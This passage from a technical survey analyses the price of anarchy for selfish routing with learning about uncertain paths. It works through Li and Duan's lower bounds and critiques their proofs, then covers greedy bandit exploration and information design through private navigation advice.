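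*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) applies patient learning to congestion. Its travellers value what they learn from a trip because they can use it on their own later trips, and they do not observe overall traffic or one another's plans. When average delays are affine in traffic, the paper bounds the loss by the familiar factor of 4/3. Because patient travellers explore on their own, crowding is the main source of waste. This result applies to a stationary traffic pattern, in which what travellers have already learned stays useful.

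## How large can the loss from too little learning become?

In Li and Duan's model where users arrive one at a time, selfish routing can take at least 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as the best plan, and this ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. For their model where many users arrive together, Li and Duan prove a lower bound on the ratio that approaches 2. In both worst cases, selfish users never try an uncertain path that is probably much quicker than the safe one.

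### One user per period

Li and Duan (2022) model one safe path and one uncertain path, with travel times that carry over from one period to the next. They choose the parameters so that neither path's expected travel time changes while everyone routes selfishly.

1. The safe path starts at ℓ_0 = Δℓ/(1 − α). Each trip then adds exactly as much delay as clears in one period, since αℓ_0 + Δℓ = ℓ_0. With α = 0.99 and Δℓ = 1, the safe path always takes 100 minutes.
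2. The uncertain path also starts at ℓ_0. In good condition it clears completely within a period (α_L = 0), and in bad condition its jam grows. The odds are such that the expected coefficient is exactly 1, so the expected travel time of the unused path stays at ℓ_0.
3. Selfish users take the safe path in a tie. Nobody ever tries the other path, every user spends ℓ_0, and the discounted total is ℓ_0·(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ℓ_0/(1 − ρ).
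4. The planner sends the first user down the uncertain path, at an expected cost of ℓ_0. If the path is in good condition and stays that way, each later user meets only the delay Δℓ left by the user before. The planner's total is then at most ℓ_0 + ρΔℓ/(1 − ρ).

Dividing the total in step 3 by the one in step 4 gives

1/(1 − ρ + ρ·Δℓ/ℓ_0).

For a given α, the ratio is 1/(1 − αρ). Because Δℓ/ℓ_0 equals 1 − α, the ratio rises to 1/(1 − ρ) as Δℓ/ℓ_0 shrinks to 0. In this limit, the safe path hardly clears between one user and the next.

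With the 100-minute path and ρ = 0.9, selfish users spend a discounted total of 1,000 minutes and the planner's users spend 109. The ratio is 9.2, close to the limit of 10. With ρ = 0.99, the totals are 10,000 and 199. The ratio is then 50, only half of the limit of 100, because the discounted times of the planner's later users add up to almost as much as the first user's time.

The limit equals the discounted number of users, 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, in which later users count for less. This is because every user spends ℓ_0 under selfish routing, while only the first does under the planner. If ρ is 0.9, the discounted number of users is 10, so the ratio is 10.

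When the uncertain path is in good condition, it clears whether or not anyone drives down it, and the first trip only reveals that it has cleared. Crowding therefore contributes nothing to the loss in this example. The delay that users add appears only in the planner's total, where it lowers the ratio, and it disappears in the limit. The loss is then the same as on the path in the last section that was permanently good or bad and that traffic did not slow.

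The loss does not depend on the tie here either. If the uncertain path starts at 110 minutes instead of 100, the planner's total rises from 109 to 119, and the ratio is still 8.4.

### When users arrive less often

Li and Duan (2025) let a user arrive in each period only with probability λ. Users are then 1/λ periods apart on average, and the proof treats every gap as exactly that long. The next user's travel time therefore counts for ρ^(1/λ) times as much as the present user's, and the safe path stays level if it starts at Δℓ/(1 − α^(1/λ)). The other steps are the same as before and lead to a lower bound of

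1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)).

With ρ = 0.9, the bound is 10 if a user arrives in every period. If λ = 0.5, the discount from one user to the next is 0.9² = 0.81. The bound then falls to 5.3 because a report is worth less when fewer people will use it soon.

λ and ρ affect the bound only through this discount from one user to the next. Li and Duan choose periods so short that two users almost never arrive in the same one. Halving each period would roughly halve λ and replace ρ by its square root, which leaves ρ^(1/λ) unchanged. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how finely the model divides time.

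In practice, the time between users' arrivals varies, which makes the worst case slightly worse. If one user is present now and each later period brings another with probability λ, the expected discounted number of users is 1 + λρ/(1 − ρ). By the argument above, the ratio can come as close to this number as we like.

| Chance of an arrival, λ | ρ = 0.9, equal gaps | ρ = 0.9, random gaps | ρ = 0.99, equal gaps | ρ = 0.99, random gaps |
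|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

Random gaps between arrivals also require a small fix to the proof. When two users arrive in quick succession, the safe path's latency rises slightly above its starting level, and a selfish user would then switch to the uncertain path. Starting both paths at a latency of Δℓ/(1 − α) prevents this, because the safe path's latency cannot rise above that level even if a user takes it in every period.

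### How rare the bad condition must be

Step 4 assumed that the first user finds the uncertain path in good condition. Let x̄ be the long-run share of time that the path is in bad condition, which is also the users' hazard belief in this example. With α_L = 0, the expected coefficient is x̄·α_H, which must equal 1, so α_H = 1/x̄. The rarer the bad condition is, the more severe it must be. If x̄ is 0.01, a bad period multiplies the travel time by 100.

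With probability x̄ the first user finds the path in bad condition, and the planner sends everyone after that down the safe path at a cost of up to ℓ_0 each. If conditions last and Δℓ is negligible, the planner's total becomes ℓ_0·[1 + ρx̄/(1 − ρ)], and the ratio is

1/(1 − ρ + ρx̄).

This formula applies to the traffic-free path, where x̄ is the probability that the path is bad. Its value stays below 1/x̄ however high ρ is.

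| Share of time in bad condition, x̄ | Growth of the jam in a bad period, α_H | Ratio with ρ = 0.9 | Ratio with ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |

The loss gets close to 1/(1 − ρ) only if the bad condition is rare compared with 1 − ρ. Li and Duan's proof is unclear on this point. They let both q_LL and q_HH, the probabilities that a good path stays good and a bad one stays bad, approach 1. They then conclude that the first user will almost certainly report no hazard because the system has been running for a long time. But a long run only brings the probability of a bad condition to x̄, which need not be small. If both probabilities are 0.999, the path is bad half the time and the first row of the table applies. The path has to leave its good condition much less often than its bad one. With q_LL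 = 0.9999 and q_HH = 0.99, for example, x̄ is about 0.01. The model allows such values, so the theorem holds, but only when the path is good far more often than bad.

The proof also works only if reports are almost perfect. Suppose users meet a hazard 80% of the time on a bad path and 20% of the time on a good one, as in one of Li and Duan's simulations, and x̄ is 0.01. After a trip without a hazard, the belief falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. Because a bad period would multiply the travel time by 100, the expected coefficient is still 0.25, and the platform's estimate for the next trip is 26 minutes, compared with 1 minute if reports were perfect. If the first user meets a hazard, which happens about one time in five even though the path is almost certainly good, the estimate rises to 389 minutes.

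Selfish users explore too little here even at a hazard belief of only 0.01. The threshold between too much and too little exploration depends on how bad the bad condition is. In this case, Li and Duan's interval for the threshold runs from 0.0099 to 0.01, so a belief of 0.01 is at the upper end.

### Does the proof survive lasting conditions?

Step 2 multiplies expected coefficients, which understates the travel time of an unused path when conditions last. The proof assumes that a good condition lasts, so the proof needs checking.

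Suppose x̄ = 0.01 and the condition never changes. An unused path that takes 100 minutes now will take either 0 or 10,000 minutes in the next period, with an average of 100. One period later it will take either 0 or 1,000,000 minutes, with an average of 10,000. The true expected travel time keeps growing, while the platform's rule keeps it at 100.

The lower bound still holds despite this error. Selfish users with the correct figure would have even more reason to avoid the uncertain path, so their total stays at ℓ_0/(1 − ρ). The planner sends someone down the path in the first period, before the two calculations diverge. More generally, the correct estimate after two periods is q_HH/x̄ times the platform's. It is lower than the platform's only if one bad period makes another less likely than usual, whereas a lasting condition would make another more likely.

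If conditions are independent, the multiplication is exact. The bound still holds if bad periods are rare enough that the planner can expect a long run of good ones.

Either way, users avoid the path because of an average travel time that hardly any actual trip would come close to. In the second period of the example, the path is empty with 99% probability, and the whole average of 100 minutes comes from the remaining 1%. Users who compared typical travel times instead of average ones would take the path immediately.

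### Many users at once

*Distributed Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) studies a model in which a random number of users, between n_min and n_max, arrive together in every period. The full proof is in a longer version, *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*. This model differs in three ways from the one in which users arrive one at a time.

First, the safe path costs each of its k users ℓ_0 + k, with ℓ_0 now fixed, so traffic there leaves no delay behind.

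Second, an uncertain path costs each of its k users

expected travel time + k + V(users on the path in the previous period).

The expected travel time comes from earlier traffic and again grows or shrinks with the path's condition. V is an error cost, the harm that wrong verdicts do by misleading later users. The platform combines all reports from a path by majority vote. More reporters make a wrong verdict less likely, so V falls. In their simulations, Li and Duan set V to 10 divided by the number of reporters, with a maximum of 20. V is therefore 10 with one reporter and about 1.4 with seven.

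Third, nobody knows how often the uncertain paths are bad in the long run. Users have only a probability distribution over this frequency, which the reports are meant to narrow. After each vote, the platform updates its hazard belief and carries it unchanged into the next period.

As before, the worst case is a network where selfish users never explore. This happens if an empty uncertain path would take at least as long as the safe path with everybody on it. The expected coefficient is again 1 and α_L is 0, so the uncertain path's expected travel time stays the same while nobody uses it.

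The proof works because one good period empties the path. Suppose α_H is 1.5, so an expected coefficient of 1 requires a hazard belief of 2/3, and suppose conditions are independent across periods. After 20 periods without traffic, the chance that none of them was good is (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. In that case, a path that started at 100 would take about 332,500. In all other cases it would take 0. The average is still exactly 100, so selfish users still avoid the path even though it is almost certainly empty.

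### How long a good path stays quick

The planner divides all users evenly among the *m* uncertain paths, with an expected delay of about ℓ_0 each. These users find the paths clear, and later users follow them. The proof then assumes the worst case, in which every later period is bad. The delay left by each path's users grows by a factor of α_H in every period, so the path fills up again.

With at most n_max/m users on each path, the travel time after k − 1 periods of this is at most

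(n_max/m) · α_H · (α_H^(k−1) − 1)/(α_H − 1).

The path has lost its advantage when this travel time, plus the crowding and error costs of n_min/m users, equals the cost ℓ_0 of an empty safe path. Solving for k gives the number of periods in the cycle, including the first one:

Ψ = 1 + log_{α_H} { 1 + m · [ℓ_0 − n_min/m − V(n_min/m)] · (α_H − 1)/(α_H · n_max) }.

In one of Li and Duan's simulations, an average of seven users per period choose between a safe path with ℓ_0 = 100 and one uncertain path with α_H = 1.5. If exactly seven arrive each period, the uncertain path's travel time rises from 0 to 10.5, 26, 50 and 85 over the next four periods, and Ψ is about 5.1.

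When ℓ_0 is so large that crowding and error costs hardly matter, the bound follows from comparing the two total costs per user over a cycle.

- Selfish users spend ℓ_0 in each of the Ψ periods, for a discounted total of ℓ_0·(1 − ρ^Ψ)/(1 − ρ).
- The planner's users spend ℓ_0 in the first period. After that, their travel time climbs from 0 to ℓ_0. It climbs faster and faster, so it stays below a straight line between those values, and its average is at most ℓ_0/2. The discounted total is at most ℓ_0 + (ℓ_0/2)·(ρ − ρ^Ψ)/(1 − ρ).

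The ratio of these totals is Li and Duan's lower bound:

2(1 − ρ^Ψ)/(2 − ρ − ρ^Ψ).

### A bound that stays below 2

The abstracts of both papers give the price of anarchy as "greater than 2", but the formula doesn't exceed 2 for any ρ below 1. To exceed 2, 1 − ρ^Ψ would have to be larger than 2 − ρ − ρ^Ψ, which requires ρ to be larger than 1.

The bound approaches 2Ψ/(1 + Ψ) as ρ approaches 1, and 2/(2 − ρ) as Ψ grows. It approaches 2 only if both happen, as the conference paper states.

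| Length of the cycle, Ψ | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Ψ → ∞ | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

Long cycles are hard to obtain because the delay grows geometrically, so Ψ rises only with the logarithm of ℓ_0. For the seven users above, with ℓ_0 = 100, the bound approaches 1.67 as ρ approaches 1. Raising ℓ_0 to 1,000 lengthens the cycle from 5.1 to 10.6 periods and raises the limit to 1.83. With ℓ_0 = 10,000, the limit is only 1.88.

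The argument also has a gap for short cycles. The comparison covers a single cycle, and it extends to an infinite horizon only if the planner can start the next cycle on the same terms. But by then the path has just carried traffic through a run of bad periods and hasn't stood empty for long, so the next explorers aren't guaranteed to find it clear. If everyone returned to the safe path after the first cycle, the bound for Ψ = 5 and ρ = 0.9 would be 1.18 instead of 1.61. The gap closes as Ψ grows, because discounting makes everything after a very long first cycle unimportant, so the limit of 2 is sound.

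### Why the two bounds differ

Li and Duan (2025) attribute the difference to the tendency of users who arrive together to spread out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the worst case, users who arrive together all take the safe path in every period, as they do when they arrive one at a time.

The larger difference between the two proofs is what they assume happens after the first exploration. When users arrive one at a time, the path stays good and later users have almost no latency. When many arrive at once, the path turns bad immediately and stays bad until it is full, so later users have an average latency of up to half of ℓ_0, which keeps the bound at 2.

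The model with many arrivals doesn't require the second assumption. Its price of anarchy is a maximum over α_H and the hazard belief, among other things, so it includes paths that are very rarely bad but extremely bad when they are. Take the seven users again, with ℓ_0 = 100, ρ = 0.9 and Li and Duan's error cost, but suppose the bad condition is so rare that it can be ignored once a clear trip has ruled it out. Suppose also that reports are reliable and that an empty uncertain path costs 107, the same as the safe path with all seven users on it.

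Selfish users then spend 107 each in every period, a discounted total of 1,070. If the planner sends all seven down the uncertain path, each spends 107 + 7 = 114 in the first period. In every later period, each spends 7 on crowding and 1.4 on errors. The discounted total is about 190, so the ratio is 5.6.

| Fixed cost of the safe path, ℓ_0 | Selfish total per user | Planner's total per user, at most | Ratio, at least |
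|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 270 | 110 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1,070 | 190 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 10,070 | 1,090 | 9.2 |

As ℓ_0 grows, the ratio approaches 10, which is again 1/(1 − ρ). The price of anarchy with many users is therefore also unbounded as ρ approaches 1, and 2 is only a loose lower bound.

The table does support a weaker version of Li and Duan's explanation. The loss is smaller when crowding accounts for much of the travel time, as in the first row. Seven users on a path delay one another however well informed they are, and crowding on the safe path pushes some of them to explore the uncertain path unless it looks even slower. When almost all of the travel time is a fixed delay that a report could help people avoid, whether they arrive together or one by one makes little difference.

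### No upper bound

Neither model has a proven upper bound on the price of anarchy under selfish routing. The upper bounds in these papers apply only to routing under the information schemes that Li and Duan propose. For single arrivals with λ less than 1, random gaps raise the ratio above 1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)), so that lower bound is not tight. For λ = 1, nobody has ruled out an instance with a ratio above 1/(1 − ρ).

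The closest result is a lemma about individual trips. According to the lemma, when the planner and a selfish user would choose different paths, the planner's choice takes that user at most 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. The argument is that later savings must make up for a longer trip now. This limits the extra delay for one user, not the total loss from selfish routing. The lemma also fails in some cases because its argument omits the delay that the selfish choice would cause later users. Suppose the safe path is empty but clears slowly, while the uncertain path takes a few seconds and clears at once. The planner may then choose the uncertain path to keep the safe one free for the next user. That trip takes a few seconds, but the lemma's limit is zero because the safe path would have taken no time.

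Both lower bounds also hold for a chain of parallel networks, where users choose again at every junction. For single arrivals, this result assumes that the odds of a change in condition stay fixed.

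## Does the loss grow with more uncertain paths or with more uncertainty?

Allowing more uncertain paths in a model cannot lower its price of anarchy, because the extra paths may be so slow that nobody should use them. On a particular kind of network, however, an extra path can lower the ratio of selfish to optimal travel time if crowding drives selfish users onto it, or raise the ratio if only the planner would try it.

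The effect of more uncertainty also depends on the kind of uncertainty. A wider range of travel times, a worse bad condition, less reliable reports and less predictable changes do not all move the ratio in the same direction.

### More paths with known travel times

Suppose 12 users choose between a safe path that always takes 4 minutes and *m* other paths, each of which takes as many minutes as it has users. (These could also be average times on uncertain paths, since risk-neutral users who travel once treat the two alike.)

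| Number of other paths, *m* | Total in the worst equilibrium | Lowest possible total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 48 | 36 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 36 | 32 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 30 | 28 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 1.00 |

With up to three such paths, selfish users put four people on each, which makes each one as slow as the safe path. Everyone spends 4 minutes, so adding a path saves no time. The planner puts only two people on each path, so each added path saves 4 minutes in total.

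With four or more uncertain paths, no selfish users take the safe path in equilibrium, and they spread more thinly over the uncertain paths as more are added. With six uncertain paths, each has two users. The planner would assign users the same way, so selfish routing no longer causes a loss.

The loss vanishes because the number of users stays at 12. If there are instead four users for every congestible path, the total travel time is 16*m* under selfish routing and 12*m* at the optimum. The ratio is then 4/3 for any *m*, which is the maximum for affine travel times on parallel paths.

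*Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* (2016) gives a bound for parallel roads with queues that also doesn't depend on the number of paths. Each road has a capacity and a length, which is the time a trip takes without queueing. The price of anarchy is at most the length of the longest road divided by that of the shortest. Suppose 1,001 users set out in every period. A short road takes 1 period and has room for 1,000 users per period, while a long road takes 10 periods and has room for one. In equilibrium, the queue on the short road grows until a trip on it also takes 10 periods, so the total travel time for each period's users is 10,010. A planner could keep the total at 1,010, so the ratio is about 9.9. Adding roads with lengths between 1 and 10 would leave the upper bound at 10.

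### More paths to learn about

Learning changes the answer, because selfish users may ignore every new path. Suppose the earlier example, in which traffic slows nobody and the safe path takes 1, now has *m* uncertain paths. Each is permanently bad with probability p, independently of the others, and takes 0 if good and 1/p if bad.

Each untried path takes 1 on average, so selfish users who break ties in favour of the safe path never try any of them. Their discounted total is 1/(1 − ρ) for every *m*. The planner tries the paths in turn until one proves good. If T_m is the planner's total with *m* untried paths,

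T_m = 1 + ρp·T_(m−1), with T_0 = 1/(1 − ρ).

The 1 is the average cost of the next trial. The trial fails with probability p, and the planner then faces the same problem with one fewer path. With ρ = 0.99, the selfish total is 100 and the ratios are as follows.

| Chance that a path is bad, p | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | Unlimited paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 20.4 | 50.5 |
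| 0.01 | 50.3 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The last column is (1 − ρp)/(1 − ρ). With p = 0.5, the chance that at least one uncertain path is good rises from 50% with one such path to 97% with five, so the planner's total falls from 50.5 to 4.9. With p = 0.01, the first uncertain path is almost certainly good, so a third one adds little.

No ratio in the table exceeds 1/(1 − ρ) = 100, and the ratio with a single uncertain path approaches that value as p shrinks. Extra uncertain paths therefore make large losses possible at less extreme values of p, but they do not raise the largest loss in this example.

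The growth also depends on the uncertain paths being independent. If one storm determines the condition of all of them, a single trial reveals the condition of every one, and the ratio stays at its value for m = 1.

### When extra options help short-sighted users

Research on multi-armed bandits seems to suggest the opposite, that short-sighted choice can do very well when there are many options. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, studied a greedy rule that tries every option once and then always takes the one with the best average result so far. In simulations with noisy results and true average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule beat standard algorithms that deliberately keep exploring.

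Bayati and colleagues call the reason "free exploration". When many options are nearly as good as the best, an unlucky result on one does little harm, because the rule soon moves to another about as good. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the total shortfall over T choices among *k* options grows no faster than the larger of *k* and T/k, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 choices, this guarantee is strongest at around 100 options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) likewise recommends the greedy rule as a baseline when there are many options and relatively little time.

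Selfish routing differs in having no compulsory first trial. Suppose one user had to try each uncertain path in the example with p = 0.5. Selfish users would then know every path's condition, and their total, including the trials, would drop from 100 to 50.5 with one path, 26.5 with two and 7.9 with five. With ten paths it would rise again, to 9.7, because most of the later trials are unnecessary. Bayati and colleagues solve the same problem by running the greedy rule on a random subset of the options.

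Patient travellers who return make such trials on their own, and *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* proves a bound of 4/3 for them that does not depend on the number of roads. The bound holds only up to a learning error that vanishes as patience grows. Because the theorem takes the network as given, it does not show how much more patience travellers would need to keep this error small on a network with more roads.

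### More paths when many users arrive together

In the model where a group of users arrives in each period, the lower bound of Li and Duan (2024) rises with *m*. With more paths, the planner can send fewer users to each, so the paths take longer to fill and the cycle length Ψ increases.

The following values assume 100 users per period, a fixed time of 1,000 on the safe path, and a bad condition that multiplies the remaining delay by 1.5. The error cost is 10 divided by the number of users reporting on a path.

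| Uncertain paths, *m* | Users on each | Cycle length, Ψ | Bound with ρ = 0.9 | Bound with ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.4 | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.73 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 15.3 | 1.78 | 1.87 |

With unlimited paths, the bound would reach its limit for long cycles, which is 1.98 when ρ = 0.99. It cannot reach this limit here because 100 users cannot occupy more than 100 paths.

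In the earlier example with seven users and one uncertain path, the ratio was 5.6, far above this bound. A second such path raises it to about 6.4, because the planner can split the users and halve the crowding. A third path doesn't raise it further, because splitting seven users three ways would leave only two or three reporters on each path, and the extra errors would outweigh the benefit of less crowding.

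### A simulation in which the loss falls

Li and Duan (2025) found the opposite trend when they simulated their model with one user per period and two to five uncertain paths. The average ratio exceeded 10 with two paths and fell as they added more. They attribute the fall to users spreading out over more paths, which reduces both congestion and the risk from a hazard on any one path.

An average can behave like this even though the worst case cannot. In the example with 12 users, spreading out reduces the loss once there are more than three congestible paths. But it does so only if selfish users take the new paths, and they should not under the settings that Li and Duan list.

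The safe path has the same values as in the earlier worst case, so it always takes 100. Each uncertain path starts at 105 with a hazard belief of one half. Its congestion coefficient is 0 in good condition and 2 in bad, which gives an expected value of 1, so its estimated travel time stays at 105. Selfish users therefore always stay on the safe path, and their total is the same with two uncertain paths or five. The planner can ignore additional paths, so adding them cannot raise the lowest possible total. Under the model's rules, the ratio of the selfish total to the lowest possible total should therefore stay level or increase as paths are added.

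The published decline must have another cause. The runs may have used different starting values. The computed plan may also have been further from the best one when there were more paths, since Li and Duan note that the planner's problem becomes very hard to solve as it grows.

One of their proofs relies on a similar idea. It assumes that the planner and selfish users have limits on how slow an uncertain path may look before they stop taking it, and that these limits converge as paths are added because more paths relieve congestion. Without congestion, the limits do not converge. In the example with p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, the planner's limit for a first trip is 50.5 times the safe path's travel time for any number of identical untried paths, while a selfish user's limit always equals the safe path's travel time.

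### Four kinds of uncertainty

In the basic examples below, selfish users never leave the safe path, so greater uncertainty does not affect their total. The ratio changes only because the planner's total changes.

| What increases | Selfish total | Planner's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of travel times around the same average | Unchanged | Falls | Rises |
| Severity of the bad condition, if it stays equally common | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |
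| Cost of errors in reports | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |
| Chance that a path's condition changes | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |

A lower ratio in the last three rows therefore doesn't mean that anyone is better off, because selfish users travel as long as before and the best plan has become worse.

### A wider spread around the same average

Suppose there is one uncertain path, which is equally likely to be permanently good or permanently bad and takes 1 on average. As before, the safe path also takes 1, traffic slows neither path, and ρ is 0.99. The uncertain path's two possible travel times can be close together or far apart.

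| Time if good | Time if bad | Selfish total | Planner's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 100 | 87.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 100 | 75.3 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 100 | 50.5 | 1.98 |

The planner benefits from the spread because only the first user bears a bad result. Everyone else returns to the safe path if the uncertain one is slow and gains if it is fast. A wider spread increases the possible gain without adding to the delay from testing the path.

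If the bad condition becomes rarer and more severe, the spread can increase further and the ratio can increase with it, as in the case above, where p = 0.01 and the ratio is about 50.

A wider spread matters to one-time users only if they dislike risk, and any added loss then comes from a rise in their own total.

### A worse bad condition

In the model with group arrivals, a larger α_H lowers Li and Duan's bound. It makes jams grow faster, so the paths the planner has explored stay quick for less time. With ten uncertain paths, ρ = 0.99 and the other values used above, raising α_H from 1.5 to 2 shortens the cycle from 9.7 to 6.7 periods and lowers the bound from 1.81 to 1.73. With α_H = 5, the cycle lasts 3.7 periods and the bound is 1.57.

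The simulated loss with one user per period also fell when Li and Duan raised α_H from 2 to 5. They attribute this to selfish users exploring less. At the stated starting values, however, selfish users do not explore in either case. With α_H = 5, the expected coefficient is 2.5 and the uncertain paths look worse every period. The fall would be expected if the change affected only the planner, because the paths are bad just as often but a bad one is much slower.

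The direction reverses if the expected coefficient is held at 1, so that a more severe bad condition must be rarer. With one user per period and ρ = 0.99, the worst-case ratio calculated earlier rises from 2 at α_H = 2 to 50 at α_H = 100. The bound for group arrivals also keeps the expected coefficient at 1, but it falls with α_H because its proof assumes an unbroken run of bad periods, however rare they are.

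### Less reliable reports

In the worst case for group arrivals, selfish users stay on the safe path, so the error cost V affects only the planner's users. The bound therefore falls slightly as V rises. In the example with ten paths, V is 1 and the bound is 1.81. The bound would be 1.77 if V were 500, half of the safe path's fixed time, and 1.63 if V were 900.

Li and Duan attribute the fall to the number of selfish users on an uncertain path approaching the planner's number as V grows. This is true if selfish users already avoid the path, because then only the planner's number can fall. If selfish users and the planner would both use the path, the equations in the longer version of Li and Duan's paper imply that the two numbers move apart, because one more minute of error cost takes half a user off the path under selfish routing but only a quarter under the planner.

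In the example of the ten commuters, suppose misleading reports add 2 minutes to each driver's trip on the hill road. The number of selfish drivers who take that road drops from two to one, while the planner still sends three. The selfish total becomes 240 minutes and the planner's 232, so the ratio rises from 1.02 to 1.03.

Unreliable reports can do more damage when users are learning about a path they were willing to try. In the earlier example, misleading hazards led users to abandon a permanently good path. With perfect reports, they would have learned that the path was good on the first trip and kept using it.

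### Less predictable conditions

A report is less useful if the path's condition may soon change. Suppose the path in the last row of the table on spread, which takes 0 or 2, changes condition with some probability in each period. It is still good half the time, so selfish users still refuse to try it.

| Chance of a change per period | Planner's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| 1% | 57.2 | 1.75 |
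| 10% | 71.9 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 100 | 1.00 |

With a 10% chance of a change, the planner sends four users down the safe path after each bad report and then tries again. With a 1% chance, it sends about 14 before trying again. At 50%, today's condition is no guide to tomorrow's, so reports are useless even to the planner.

Li and Duan (2025) study a different kind of unpredictability, in which the odds themselves fluctuate. The probability that a good path stays good varies at random from period to period, by up to σ from its average, and so does the probability that a bad path stays bad. Their lower bound on the price of anarchy becomes

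(1 − σρ^(1/λ))/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)).

If a user arrives in every period and ρ is 0.9, the bound falls from 10 at σ = 0 to 5.5 at σ = 0.5. In the argument for the bound, σ is the chance that the path the planner is using turns bad, so a higher σ raises the planner's total but does not change the selfish total.

The formula does not follow from the proof. In the proof, the planner can return to the safe path for good once the uncertain path turns bad. If the uncertain path turns bad with probability 0.5 in each period, the planner's total is about 9.2 times the safe path's travel time. The selfish total is 10 times that travel time, so the proof supports a ratio of only 1.1. The published ratio of 5.5 would require the planner's total to be 1.8 times the safe path's travel time.

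But the proof also underestimates how well the planner can do. It sets the average probability that a good path stays good close to 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, large drops below that average must be very rare, and σ greatly overstates the usual chance that a good path turns bad. If the fluctuations are independent and nobody knows them in advance, the probability of any sequence of conditions depends only on the average probabilities. The model then behaves exactly as it does without fluctuations, and the ratio can still approach 10 whatever σ is.

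In Li and Duan's simulations, the loss rises with σ in some cases and falls in others. They drew each probability uniformly from the range within σ of a central value, cut off at 1. The cut-off lowers the average as σ grows. For example, a central value of 0.99 with σ = 0.2 gives a range from 0.79 to 1 and an average of 0.895.

| Central probability of staying good | Central probability of staying bad | Long-run share of bad periods, σ = 0 | Same share, σ = 0.2 | Simulated loss as σ grows |
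|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9% | 41% | Rises |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 91% | 59% | Falls, from 18 to under 15 |

Li and Duan attribute both trends to the changing share of bad periods. The simulations therefore show what happens when paths are bad more or less often, but not the effect of unpredictability by itself. Isolating that effect would require keeping the average the same, for instance by letting a probability of 0.8 vary between 0.6 and 1.

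## Can information or tolls reduce the loss?

Information and tolls can both reduce the loss. A navigation service that knows more than its users can sometimes achieve the planner's division of traffic by choosing what to tell each user, but only while users are unsure about the paths. Tolls also work when everyone knows every travel time, and a payment can persuade a user to try a path that looks slow.

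### Private advice for a single trip

Suppose a continuum of drivers each choose once between two roads. The safe road always takes 60 minutes. The uncertain road takes 60x minutes in good condition, where x is the share of drivers using it, like the congestible path in Pigou's network. One morning in five, it is in bad condition and takes 150 minutes longer. A navigation service knows the road's condition each morning, but the drivers know only the odds.

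Telling all drivers the condition of the uncertain road saves them no time. On good mornings they all take the uncertain road, which then takes 60 minutes, and on bad mornings they all take the safe one. Without this information, half of them take the uncertain road, which then averages 60 minutes. Any public forecast has the same result, because drivers who share a belief keep joining the uncertain road until they expect it to be no quicker than the safe one.

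Private advice does better. On a good morning, the service advises a random half of the drivers to take the uncertain road and the rest to take the safe road. On a bad morning, it advises everyone to take the safe road.

| What the service tells drivers | Average minutes, good morning | Average minutes, bad morning | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 120 | 60 |
| The condition, to everybody | 60 | 60 | 60 |
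| Private advice | 45 | 60 | 48 |

A planner who knew the condition and could give orders would also get 48 minutes. The drivers follow the advice out of self-interest. Those sent to the uncertain road know that it is good and will take 30 minutes. Drivers sent to the safe road can't be sure of the other road's condition. Half of all drivers get this advice on the 80% of mornings when the uncertain road is good, and everyone gets it on the other 20%, so the chance that the road is good, given this advice, is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Switching to it would therefore take ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 150 = 70 minutes on average.

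The scheme depends on the bad condition adding enough delay. If it added only 90 minutes, switching would take 50 minutes on average, so drivers would ignore the advice. The service would then have to send about 65% of them down the uncertain road on good mornings, and the overall average would be 49 minutes.

Economists call this approach information design. *Reducing Congestion through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2017) and *Informational Incentives for Congestion Games* (Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2017) apply it to users who travel once.

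It also works for the ten commuters. With full information they spend a combined 215 minutes on average, and an informed planner would reduce this to 213. To match the planner, a service sends six drivers over the hills on a good morning and one on a bad morning. No driver gains by ignoring the advice. A driver sent to the ring road expects to spend 22.5 minutes there, compared with 28.4 on the hill road, and a driver sent over the hills expects to spend 19.1 minutes there, compared with 20.7 on the ring road.

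### When users do not know which path is which

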